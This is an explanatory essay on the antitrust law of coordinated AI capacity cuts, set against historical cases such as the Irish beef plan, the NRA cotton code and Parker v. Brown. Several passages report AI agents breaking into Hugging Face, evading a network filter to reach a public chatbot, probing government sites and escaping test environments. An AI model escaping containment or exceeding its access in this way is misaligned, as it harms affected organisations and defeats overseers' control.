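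A company can commit to pausing without a rival's agreement. Many developers have published policies on when they would stop work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists conditions for halting development among their recurring elements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. These policies are promises to the public, but they become evidence of an agreement if one company makes its promise in exchange for another's.

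How a provider notifies others also affects the legal risk. A public warning about a dangerous capability has an obvious purpose other than collusion, since customers and security agencies can use it too. A private message telling three rivals how much capacity a provider will withdraw, and for how long, is much harder to explain. Felstead warns that exchanges of commercially sensitive information can help companies coordinate even without a formal agreement.

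Outsiders can also verify the cuts. Throttling is probably easier to observe than a pause in training, because customers notice tighter usage limits and slower answers within minutes. Rivals can therefore learn about a cut without asking for each other's records, and a jury may question their reasons if they share those records anyway.

Felstead is clearly right about penalties. A provider has no basis for fining a rival that returns to full service unless the rival promised not to. The temptation to return is large, as the revenue figures in the 72-hour example showed.

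So the claim is strong for a pause that must last months with billions of dollars at stake. But a three-day cut might hold without penalties if each provider fears the agents enough and can see what the others are doing.

### Four designs for throttling

Alaga and Schuett's scheme responds to a test result, usually before anyone has been hurt, whereas emergency throttling responds to harm that is already spreading. In an emergency, the providers have hours rather than months to act, so they would need to settle most of the details beforehand. The table adapts the scheme to the four providers in the earlier example.

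| Design | What happens in the emergency | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Own trigger | Each provider cuts when its own published conditions occur | Little, unless the providers wrote their triggers together |
| Matching | One provider cuts; the others see it and decide whether to follow | Similar cuts close together in time, plus any private contact |
| Common alarm | An outside body warns all four, and each cuts | Contracts with that body, and each provider's knowledge that the others will obey |
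| Joint cap | All four cut to 60% for 72 hours | The signed agreement |

A provider's own trigger should depend on facts about its own systems. For example, the provider might announce that it will cut inference by up to half if self-spreading agents appear in more than 1% of its accounts and its engineers can't isolate them within an hour. Section 1 doesn't apply to such a decision. The Sherman Act's separate ban on monopolization is unlikely to apply either, since a provider that cuts its own service sends customers to its rivals.

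A trigger that depends on what rivals do is riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two large American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts that the company would raise its prices but would return to a price war if its rival kept competing for its customers. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. It brought the case under the FTC Act rather than the Sherman Act, so it didn't have to show that the rival had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006.

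European law is slightly riskier for a company acting alone. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and it lists "limiting production" in a way that harms consumers as an example of abuse. A dominant provider could in principle face a complaint over a cut it made by itself, though it could argue that safety objectively justified the cut.

### OpenAI's pauses

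OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its AI work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August, when the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued.

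On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to company statements quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The pause ended on 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

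None of these decisions needed an antitrust exemption. On the public record, OpenAI made each one alone, because of problems in its own systems. It also set its own condition for restarting, which was that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Neither the decisions nor the restart condition depended on whether Anthropic or Google also paused.

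The pauses are only a partial precedent for throttling, however, because the inference OpenAI cut was for its own researchers. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran normally throughout the September pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

In September, OpenAI restricted sign-ups for an ordinary commercial reason. Heavy use of its Astra models had left it short of computing power, so it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough for existing ones. A company may ration its own product this way, but if three providers had agreed to close their sign-ups in the same week, they would have had to justify an agreement to limit output.

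*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also reports that Altman raised at a staff meeting the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI has since put similar ideas in writing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which lists "collective action among frontier labs" as one part of pacing AI development. If several labs pause at about the same time in future, a plaintiff will probably quote these statements to argue that the companies did not decide separately, though the statements don't turn OpenAI's past pauses into agreements.

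### The cost of acting alone

OpenAI said the stricter security after the Hugging Face breach had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said one of the measures, a new system that monitors models for signs of dangerous behaviour, needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

With a fixed stock of computers, that overhead cuts output. Every 100 units of monitored inference now require 120 units of computing power, so a provider with 100 units can deliver only about 83 (100 ÷ 1.2). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said the overhead comes from internal research and that it won't pass the cost on to customers. A provider that monitored all its customers' traffic this way would have to buy more computers or serve about 17% less, while a rival that skipped the monitoring could keep selling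 at full capacity.

A company that throttles on its own loses revenue more directly, as in the earlier example, which left out the customers who switch during the three days and never come back. OpenAI's experience is weak evidence of how many would leave, because it kept the services that customers pay for running during its pauses.

Acting alone may also not make anyone safer. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. Anthropic added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Similarly, the agents in the throttling example could move to another provider.

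### Watching and matching

If one provider pauses first, its rivals might follow. This is lawful as long as each company decides for itself, even if they all watch one another.

Suppose one provider cuts its AI capacity by 40% at noon and publishes the technical fingerprints of the agents that prompted the cut. At two o'clock, a second provider finds the same agents in its accounts and cuts capacity by 30%. A third cuts 50% at four. A fourth finds nothing and makes no cut. The different times and sizes of the cuts, along with the engineers' records of what they found, would help show that each company made its own decision.

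Something roughly like this happened with training in the summer of 2026. 北京商报 reported that in July and August Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Two rivals were therefore holding back some training within months of each other, but each had found its own models escaping, so it would be hard to infer an agreement from the parallel pauses alone.

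Matching is fairly safe legally because no provider has promised to follow the others, but the lack of a promise makes it unreliable. It also takes time, and in this example the agents have four hours to spread before the third provider acts.

### The common alarm

An outside body that watches for harmful agents across all four providers could warn them at the same time. The cut can then be fast. A central system at OpenAI can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so most of the delay in a joint response would come from deciding what to do.

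With a common alarm, the providers never have to speak to one another, but competitors can still form an agreement through a go-between. Lawyers call this a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. The go-between is the hub, and it makes a separate deal with each competitor, or spoke. These remain only separate deals unless there is also a rim, which is an understanding among the competitors that they are all taking part.

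In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema chain was the hub and the film distributors were the rim, each going along with a plan it knew the others had received. *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) is closer to throttling. The retailer wanted toy makers to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs. The makers were reluctant to give up those sales alone, so the retailer relayed assurances between them that their competitors would do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had agreed with one another as well as with the retailer.

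Suppose each provider signs its own contract with the alarm body and promises to cut to 60% whenever the alarm sounds. Each knows that the other three have signed, and none would have signed otherwise, because cutting alone loses money. A court could easily find a rim, meaning an agreement among the providers themselves. Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor has the same weakness, since the separate contracts are meant to make every developer stop when one developer's model fails. Using a go-between would not soften the legal test either. The Ninth Circuit explained in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) that courts split such a conspiracy into its parts and judge the agreement among competitors as they would any other.

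The same decision shows that companies can respond to a common influence without conspiring. Guitar makers had adopted similar limits on advertised prices under pressure from Guitar Center, their largest retailer. The court dismissed the case because each maker had its own reason to keep Guitar Center happy. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit also rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software but remained free to ignore its recommendations.

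A legally safer alarm would describe the agents and how serious the threat is, and leave the response to each provider. The providers would not promise to obey it, and the alarm body would not share one provider's plans with the others, but some providers might ignore the alarm. Having a government agency send it would remove the private hub, but an agreement among the providers to obey it would still be an agreement under antitrust law.

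Silent compliance is riskier under EU law. In 2009 the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Eturas* (2016) that a court could presume that any agency that knew of the message had joined a concerted practice. An agency could rebut the presumption by objecting publicly, reporting the message to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts. If an alarm notified four providers that all of them were going down to 60%, a provider that read it and quietly complied could face liability without having signed anything.

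### A joint cap and the professional-standards argument

With a signed cap, nobody would dispute that there was an agreement. The providers would have to argue about which rule applies, and Cullen O'Keefe has suggested one way in which a joint safety rule might earn the rule of reason. Professions such as medicine and law often restrict competition among their own members through ethical standards, and the Supreme Court has sometimes judged those standards less harshly than similar rules in other businesses. According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a standard would have to meet three conditions:

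- A professional body issues it.
- It doesn't directly affect price or the level of output.
- It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

O'Keefe's example is a body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, that forbids its members to build unsafe AI. O'Keefe claims only that there is a plausible argument for judging the ban under the rule of reason, not that it would clearly win in court or be legal.

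Two Supreme Court cases about dentists show how courts may treat a profession's claim that its restrictions protect the public. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect the quality of care. The Court declined to apply the per se rule to a professional association's policy but still found the policy unlawful. The Court was more receptive in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), where it ordered a fuller review of an association's limits on advertising because they might have protected patients who couldn't judge dentists' claims for themselves.

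A joint cap at 60% fails the condition on output. The four providers are also companies that sell a product, and forming an association wouldn't make them a profession. Felstead raises the possibility that a shared auditor could count as a standard-setting body, which a 2004 law guarantees will be judged under the rule of reason. But that law doesn't protect the companies that take part in the body.

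O'Keefe's argument applies much better to a rule about how engineers work. A professional code might forbid engineers to run autonomous agents for customers without monitoring that can find and isolate infected accounts. Customers can't easily check the monitoring, so the code would address a real gap in what they know. The code might still reduce capacity, by as much as 17% if the overhead resembled OpenAI's, but no one would have agreed on a level of output. If the monitoring worked, providers could shut down only the infected accounts. If it failed and they turned to a joint cap, the code would give them no legal protection.

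## The Irish beef plan and other European capacity cuts

Article 101(3) lets rivals in Europe try to justify even an agreement to cut output. Ten Irish beef processors relied on it in more than seven years of litigation over a plan to close a quarter of their industry's capacity. An Irish court rejected the defence in 2006, and the processors abandoned a second attempt in 2011 before the court ruled again.

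### Paying rivals to close

By the late 1990s Ireland had more beef-processing capacity than it needed. A 1998 study for the government and the industry concluded that the number of processors should fall from 20 to between four and six, and that those that stayed should compensate those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions a year later. In May 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the plan, according to the European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008).

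The companies that left were to remove about 25% of active capacity, enough to process 420,000 cattle a year. They would shut their plants and sell the equipment only abroad or to the remaining companies as backup and spare parts. They also promised that the land would not be used for beef processing for five years and that they would stay out of the Irish industry for two.

The remaining companies would fund the payments through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. A company that usually slaughtered 100,000 cattle a year would pay €200,000. If it slaughtered 10% more, it would pay another €110,000 for the extra 10,000 animals.

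Even at the busiest time of year, the industry had about 32% more capacity than it needed. BIDS therefore argued that its plan would cut capacity without cutting output, and the remaining companies would still set their own prices and volumes. BIDS told Ireland's Competition Authority about the plan, and the Authority sued in June 2003 to stop it. In 2006 the Irish High Court held that the plan did not fall under the ban in Article 101(1) but also did not meet the requirements for an exemption. On appeal, the Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the plan was a restriction by object.

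### Why good intentions did not help

The European court held that the Irish beef plan had the object of restricting competition. Each company must decide its policy independently, and the processors had replaced the risks of competition with cooperation. Without the plan, a processor that wanted better profits would have had to compete harder or merge. The €11 levy discouraged the remaining companies from growing. The limits on selling old plants kept newcomers out, because building a plant costs much more than taking one over.

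BIDS said it only wanted to rescue an industry in trouble. The court called such motives "irrelevant" to whether the agreement fell under the ban, though they might count later, under Article 101(3). It treated the two-year and five-year limits the same way, so a 72-hour limit probably wouldn't keep AI throttling outside the ban. *ECJ's Ruling in Beef Industry Case* (Svetlicinii, 2008) highlights that an agreement can fall under the ban without matching one of the treaty's examples. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions.

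Joint throttling limits output more directly than the beef plan did, because the four AI providers would agree to freeze capacity or leave it unused. BIDS pointed out in its defence that its members had made no such agreement.

Newer case law would help the providers. In *Groupement des cartes bancaires* (2014), the Court of Justice stressed that courts should apply the "by object" label only to agreements so harmful that nobody needs to examine their effects. The providers could argue that a three-day cut during an attack isn't that harmful. If they won that point, they could also cite *Wouters* (2002), in which the court upheld a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it served the proper practice of law. They would have to win it first, because the court ruled out that kind of public-interest justification for restrictions by object in *European Superleague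 Company* (2023).

The Irish government's encouragement did not protect the processors. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), a case about Italian match manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that a national law can shield companies from penalties for restricting competition if it compels them to do so, but not if it merely encourages them. Four AI providers would therefore be in a much weaker position with a minister's public support than with a binding order.

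The beef case went back to the Irish High Court, which had to reconsider the exemption, with BIDS bearing the burden of proof. The European Commission submitted observations because companies across Europe were citing the economic downturn to justify similar agreements. In January 2011 BIDS withdrew its claim and agreed to contribute substantially to the Authority's costs, according to the CCPC's *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, a summary by the Authority's successor. The agreement remained illegal, and the companies had never put it into effect.

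### Fibres, bricks and empty ships

Despite the 2006 ruling, BIDS had some reason to hope for an exemption, because the Commission had approved joint capacity cuts before. Lawyers call such agreements *crisis cartels*.

Europe's main producers of synthetic fibres agreed in 1978 to reduce surplus capacity, but the Commission objected, as Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, notes. The agreement also divided sales among the producers. Ten of them later signed a version that covered only capacity, with a deadline of mid-1986 (Hansard's *Synthetic fibres agreement* (1983)). The Commission exempted this version, with its planned cut of about 18%, in 1984.

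The Commission accepted that demand would not recover soon and that market forces had failed to close enough plants. With fewer plants, each could run closer to full capacity and at lower cost, and planned closures would be easier on workers. Customers would benefit from a healthier industry whose members still competed on price.

In April 1994 the Commission approved, for similar reasons, a Dutch plan under which brick makers would permanently close plants able to make about 217 million bricks a year and share the cost. In both cases the Commission barred the companies from exchanging figures on their individual output and deliveries. Konrad, a German member of the European Parliament, later questioned whether the Commission had understood the brick market. *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry* (Konrad, 2002) pointed out that the exemption covered only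 common bricks, and said that Dutch companies made almost none.

The Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) warned companies not to rely on either decision. The Authority's main objection was that the Commission had asked whether the restrictions were necessary to reduce capacity, while the treaty requires them to be necessary for a benefit that consumers share. Almost any crisis cartel could pass the Commission's test, because an agreement to close plants is a way to reduce capacity. The Authority had just spent years fighting BIDS, so it wasn't neutral, but the wording of the treaty supports its objection.

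The Europe Asia Trades Agreement, a container shipping case, is closer to throttling. Shipping lines agreed to leave part of their capacity unused and to exchange information. The European Commission ruled against them in 1999 and refused an exemption. Closing a fibre plant saves the cost of running it, but a ship with empty slots still has to sail. A throttled AI provider likewise keeps paying for its computers and saves little besides electricity. So it can't use the cost argument that worked for fibres and bricks, and would have to justify the cut by the harm it prevents.

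### Would the 72-hour cut qualify?

An agreement must meet all four conditions of Article 101(3), and the companies bear the burden of proof.

The providers must first show that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Competition Authority expects them to explain how the agreement causes the benefit, how likely the benefit is and how large it would be, with figures that others can check. In the throttling example, customers lose 1.2 days of service to avoid a feared two-day outage. Even if the cut is certain to prevent that outage, the outage has to be more than 60% likely before customers can expect to lose less service with the cut than without it (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). That threshold would be lower if the cut also prevented theft or damage in customers' accounts. The providers would need to record their estimates at the time, because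 a court is unlikely to trust figures they work out after being sued.

Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefit. "Consumers" means the product's direct and indirect users, who as a group must end up no worse off. The exemption can still apply if a few business customers lose heavily, as long as customers overall gain enough. Freezing prices and crediting subscribers for the lost service would make this condition easier to prove.

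The harder problem is that many of the people protected may not be customers. Suppose customers lose $40 million in service because of the cut, which prevents $400 million of damage across society. If customers would have suffered a quarter of that damage, they gain $100 million and the agreement meets the condition. If they would have suffered only 5%, they gain $20 million, which is less than they lose, and the agreement fails even though society is $360 million better off. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow for wider "collective benefits", such as cleaner air, but only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers and the customers' share makes up for their loss.

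The Commission once took a more generous view, in its *CECED* decision (1999), which exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines, and said those benefits would have been enough even if individual buyers had gained nothing. But buyers did gain, through lower electricity bills, so the decision didn't depend on that statement. In the United Kingdom, whose law has the same four conditions, the competition authority's *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) counts benefits to all British consumers when an agreement tackles climate change, but makes no such allowance for AI safety. The providers should therefore assume that public benefits count only to the extent that their customers share them.

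The restrictions must be indispensable to the benefit, and the providers have a better case on this point than the beef processors did. The Authority asked whether competition would cure the overcapacity within a reasonable time. In beef that might have taken years, but the delay would not have caused a disaster. Competition won't stop harmful agents from spreading over an afternoon, and a provider that cuts capacity alone may just send the agents to a rival.

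The providers would still have to defend every term of the agreement. If one provider finds agents in 5% of its accounts and another finds them in 0.1%, a uniform 40% cut looks excessive for the second. An exemption also lasts only as long as the facts support it. If engineers learn to isolate infected accounts 30 hours into a 72-hour cut, the remaining 42 hours lose their justification. An agreement that ended automatically once the accounts could be isolated would be much easier to defend than one with a fixed term.

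Finally, the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The Authority thinks a capacity agreement is unlikely to pass if its members hold a large share of the market and it prevents expansion. A 60% cap would prevent expansion, since none of the four could win a customer by offering more service. But they could still compete on price and quality, other providers could serve the customers they turned away, and all four would return to full capacity within days. The Court of Justice said in the beef case that time limits might matter under Article 101(3), and they help most with this condition. A beef processor that dismantled its plant and stayed out of the market for two years could be gone for good, but a three-day cut is unlikely to drive an AI provider out of business.

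### Nobody to ask for an exemption

The fibre and brick makers could ask the Commission for a decision. Since May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 took effect, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions. An agreement that does is lawful from the start without approval. If they judge wrongly, the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and customers can sue for their losses.

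This suits an emergency in that the providers don't have to wait for permission. But they would have to assess the evidence in a few hours, knowing that an authority or a court might disagree years later.

Companies can still seek informal guidance. The Commission can issue a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question, but the letter doesn't bind courts, and the Commission has no duty to answer within hours. It set up a faster arrangement during the Covid-19 pandemic. National authorities can also give their views. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, raised no objection to a plan for reusing the pallets that carry bricks (*brick manufacturers are allowed to jointly create a deposit fee system*). Boyce (2026), in *Cooperation on more sustainable brick pallets cleared by Dutch regulator*, reported that ACM had made the companies commit to further investment in sustainable pallets. The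 plan cut costs and did no harm to buyers, so it was far easier to approve than a joint cut in service would be.

The Commission's guidelines also contain a soft safe harbour for standards that competitors write together, but Constantin noted in September 2026 that it covers only sustainability standards. A cap on output would not count as a standard even if "sustainability" were read broadly. Constantin also reported that nobody had asked the EU for the kind of clearance Amodei wanted from the US government.

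The EU responded to Amodei's essay by insisting that AI companies prove they comply with its safety requirements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. In a speech about AI at a New York conference on 17 September, published by the European Commission, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". Her position, which Law360 summarised in the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, was far from Amodei's view that competitive pressure was part of the danger. A senior American official was more open, telling either Law360's reporters or the same audience that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The Commission has separate powers over AI models under the EU's AI Act, but it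 does not appear to have said whether rival providers could rely on Article 101(3) for a joint emergency cut.

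## Output limits in American cotton, oil and raisins

A minister's task force supported the Irish beef processors, but that did not protect them in court. American companies have also limited supply with official support, and how well that support protected them depended on its legal form. In 1933 cotton mills got a federal exemption from antitrust law, which lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against the statute behind it. Oil companies had sympathetic officials in 1935, but a jury still convicted them. California's raisin growers had a state programme backed by criminal penalties, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

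### The cotton code

In 1933, American cotton mills could make far more cloth than they could sell. A mill that cut its machine hours alone lost orders to rivals, and an agreement to cut hours together would have risked prosecution. The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed that June to fight the Depression, removed both obstacles.

The Act let a trade association write a "code of fair competition" for its industry and ask the president to approve it. The president first had to find that the association truly represented the industry and that the code wasn't designed to promote monopoly or drive out small firms. Anything a company did in compliance with an approved code was exempt from antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court described these provisions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), which arose from the oil industry.

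The mills had drafted a code before the Act passed the Senate. George Sloan, who ran their trade association, gave President Franklin Roosevelt the draft, which offered a 40-hour working week. Roosevelt replied, "Not good enough," according to Time. After negotiations with industry and labour leaders, he approved a revised code on 9 July. It set minimum wages, ended child labour in the mills, and limited their machines to two 40-hour shifts a week. A mill that had been running two 55-hour shifts would lose 30 of its 110 weekly machine hours, or 27%.

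Roosevelt (1933) said in *Statement on Approving the First N.R.A. Code* that the law let employers do by agreement what "none of them could do separately and live in competition". He was explaining how child labour had ended in a day, but the staff who petitioned for an AI slowdown in 2026 described their own industry in much the same way. About 23% of the industry hadn't signed the code when Roosevelt approved it, and Time's *INDUSTRY* reported that those mills would have to agree or "be forced in".

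Government control was looser than the procedure suggests. Roosevelt's first approval would have lapsed after four months unless renewed. A week later the mills asked him to drop that condition, and he did so in *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933). The industry's own committee, as the "Code Authority", ran the code and proposed new limits. In February 1934, for example, the government amended the *Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1934) to adopt the committee's recommendation that certain finishing machines also be limited to two 40-hour shifts.

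The mills also used the code for short-term cuts. The official collection *Codes of Fair Competition* lists temporary or emergency limits on machine hours for makers of yarn and wide bed sheets. In the summer of 1934 the government approved a broader twelve-week cut of about a quarter. The cut was legal under antitrust law, but workers lost pay along with their hours, and their anger fed a national textile strike that September.

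The Supreme Court ended the system on 27 May 1935 with *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The Schechter brothers ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, and the Court unanimously threw out their convictions for breaking the live poultry code. It held that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to make law by leaving trade groups to draft the codes and offering the president almost no guidance on what they should contain. It also held that federal power over interstate commerce didn't reach a local slaughterhouse's sales to local shops. The government had cited the economic emergency, but the Court answered that an emergency doesn't create new constitutional powers.

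Courts now read the commerce power much more broadly. Congress still may not give away its legislative power, though the Supreme Court has hardly used that rule since the 1930s. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a statute under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided on them. A law that let AI providers draft their own emergency throttling plan would therefore be safer if Congress said what kind of emergency justified a cut and gave a federal official the power to change or reject the plan.

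### Socony-Vacuum and the officials who knew

The oil industry also had a code and a surplus. Prospectors had found an enormous field in East Texas in 1930, and at one point the price of crude oil fell to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Texas set production limits, but producers ignored them and sold the excess, called "hot oil", at a discount. Independent refiners who bought legal oil couldn't compete with gasoline made from hot oil. They had little storage, so they sold their gasoline, called "distress gasoline", for whatever they could get.

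Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the oil code. In 1934 he formally approved four programmes under which large companies bought surplus gasoline from independents at set prices. The programmes didn't last long, because the Justice Department questioned their legality. That July Ickes also wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum, "requesting and authorizing" him to set up committees to calm local price wars and "stabilize the price level".

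Early in 1935 a committee that Arnott had appointed designed a new buying programme. Each month it surveyed how much distress gasoline the independent refiners had, usually 600 to 800 railway tank cars. Each large company chose one or more small refiners as its "dancing partner" and bought their surplus at the going market price, which kept the surplus from lowering prices. Nobody signed a contract or faced a penalty for dropping out. Until that June an official committee under the oil code paid some of the organizers' expenses. When *Schechter* ended the codes, the companies met and decided to continue the programme.

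The Justice Department prosecuted the companies, and in 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The Court's treatment of official approval in *Socony-Vacuum* matters more for joint throttling than the sweeping statement of the per se rule for which lawyers mostly remember the case. Congress had provided one way to get immunity, a code approved by the president, and nobody had obtained that approval for this programme. Even if officials had known about the buying and "winked at" it, the Court said, the companies had no immunity, because otherwise "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen.

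The companies' position deserves some sympathy, because a cabinet member had asked one of them in writing to help stabilize prices, and federal officials had worked closely with Arnott's committees. But the letter dealt with price wars, required any action to respect the Act's ban on monopolistic codes, and didn't approve this buying programme. The industry also knew from four earlier programmes how formal approval worked.

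The trial judge had excluded evidence that officials encouraged the programme, and the Court agreed that this evidence couldn't be used to justify price-fixing. A jury might therefore never hear that an official had encouraged a joint cut in AI capacity, at least as a justification for it. The Court added that even a valid approval would have expired with the Recovery Act in June 1935, and that a conspiracy is renewed each day it continues. If the government authorized a joint cut in AI capacity and then withdrew the authorization after 30 hours, providers that continued the cut for the full 72 hours would not be covered by it for the last 42.

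### Asking Texas for an order

While Arnott's group was buying gasoline, Texas was openly limiting oil production. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil, set a total and divided it among producers, a practice called *prorationing*. Other states did the same. Because states imposed these quotas, a producer that obeyed one wasn't agreeing with anyone to pump less.

The hot oil trade shows that an order needs enforcement too. Texas couldn't stop the illegal oil at first, and in January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down an early federal attempt to block it from crossing state lines. Congress passed a new ban the next month, and the flow dropped soon afterwards.

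Texas last imposed such quotas in the 1970s, and in 2020 it refused to bring them back. The pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil just as Saudi Arabia was raising output. On 30 March two producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the commission to order cuts, citing the commission's power to prevent waste of oil and gas (McGinnis Lochridge's account of the decision).

The hearing on 14 April lasted ten hours and drew dozens of speakers, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Railroad Commission of Texas Decision on Prorating Oil Production* (2020). Pioneer's chief executive, Scott Sheffield, told the commissioners that without long-term regulation "we will disappear as an industry".

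Hunton's *Railroad Commission of Texas Delays Vote on Oil Production Cuts* describes a fairly complete plan from Ryan Sitton, one of the three commissioners. Producers pumping more than 1,000 barrels a day would cut output by 20% from their late 2019 level, and the commission would review the cut at least monthly. Texas would act only if other states and countries together cut another four million barrels a day. Much of this would carry over to a throttling order: a fixed baseline, an exemption for small companies, frequent review, and some assurance that the cut won't just send business elsewhere.

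The other two commissioners weren't persuaded. Wayne Christian objected on free-market grounds, and Christi Craddick expected the commission to end up in court, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas agency won't cut oil production despite cratering prices* (2020). Other opponents doubted that the state had the staff to enforce quotas. Sitton didn't have the votes and never made a motion for cuts, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas regulators steer clear of mandating oil production cuts* (2020) reported. On 5 May, 36 days after the producers made their request, the commission dismissed it by two votes to one (Railroad Commission of Texas' *Christian Votes No on Proration* (2020)).

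Asking the government to limit output carried little antitrust risk, because *Noerr-Pennington* protects genuine requests for government action. Private coordination does not have that protection. At the end of August 2026 a federal judge ruled that shale producers must face claims that they conspired to hold back output. MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026) quotes the judge as relying on their parallel cuts and on allegations about their communications, common ownership and unusual production decisions. Pioneer is among the defendants, according to PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026). The producers may still win, since the judge decided only that the claims were plausible.

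In 2024 the FTC alleged that Sheffield had used public and private messages to encourage producers to restrain output, and it had Exxon, which was buying Pioneer, agree to keep him off its board. Sheffield disputed the allegations. Under a new majority, the FTC's 2025 *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancelled the restriction because the original complaint hadn't shown that the merger itself made coordination more likely. AI providers that rely on the goodwill of one administration's enforcers risk losing it under the next.

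### Raisins and the state of California

California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world's crop. Prices had collapsed after a boom in the early 1920s, and growers kept producing more than they could sell. Under a state law, ten growers could petition for a marketing programme. A state commission held hearings, and a committee chosen from the growers' nominees drafted the terms. The programme took effect only if it was approved by the commission and by 65% of growers, owning at least 51% of the acreage.

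For the 1940 crop, a grower could sell only 30% of the standard raisins on the open market. Half went into a "stabilization pool", which the committee sold off gradually, and at least 20% went into a "surplus pool" for by-products and similar uses. Growers were getting about $45 a ton before the programme and $55 or more immediately afterwards. A grower with 100 tons would have received $4,500 by selling it all at the old price. Under the programme, the grower would have received $1,575 from selling 30 tons at $55, less a fee of $2.50 a ton. The committee also paid advances of at least $50 a ton on the 50 tons in the stabilization pool and $25 a ton on the 20 tons of surplus, which added $3,000 and brought the total to $4,575.

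Porter Brown, who grew and packed raisins, sued because he had already contracted to sell more than the programme would allow. A lower court blocked the programme, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Harlan Stone (1943), in *Parker v. Brown*, assumed that the same scheme would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had set it up by private agreement. But the programme's authority came from the state's "legislative command", and he found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress meant to stop states from governing their own economies. The doctrine of *state-action immunity* comes from this ruling.

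The growers had proposed the limits, helped write them and voted on them, much as the mill owners had with the cotton code. Stone relied on the fact that the state had adopted the programme and enforced it with criminal penalties. He also wrote that a state can't immunize companies simply by authorizing them to break the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful.

The Agriculture Department had helped draft the programme, and a federal corporation had lent it more than $5 million, but the Justice Department's lawyers told the Court that it was illegal. AI providers that jointly limit capacity with one agency's support could likewise find another agency arguing that the limits are illegal.

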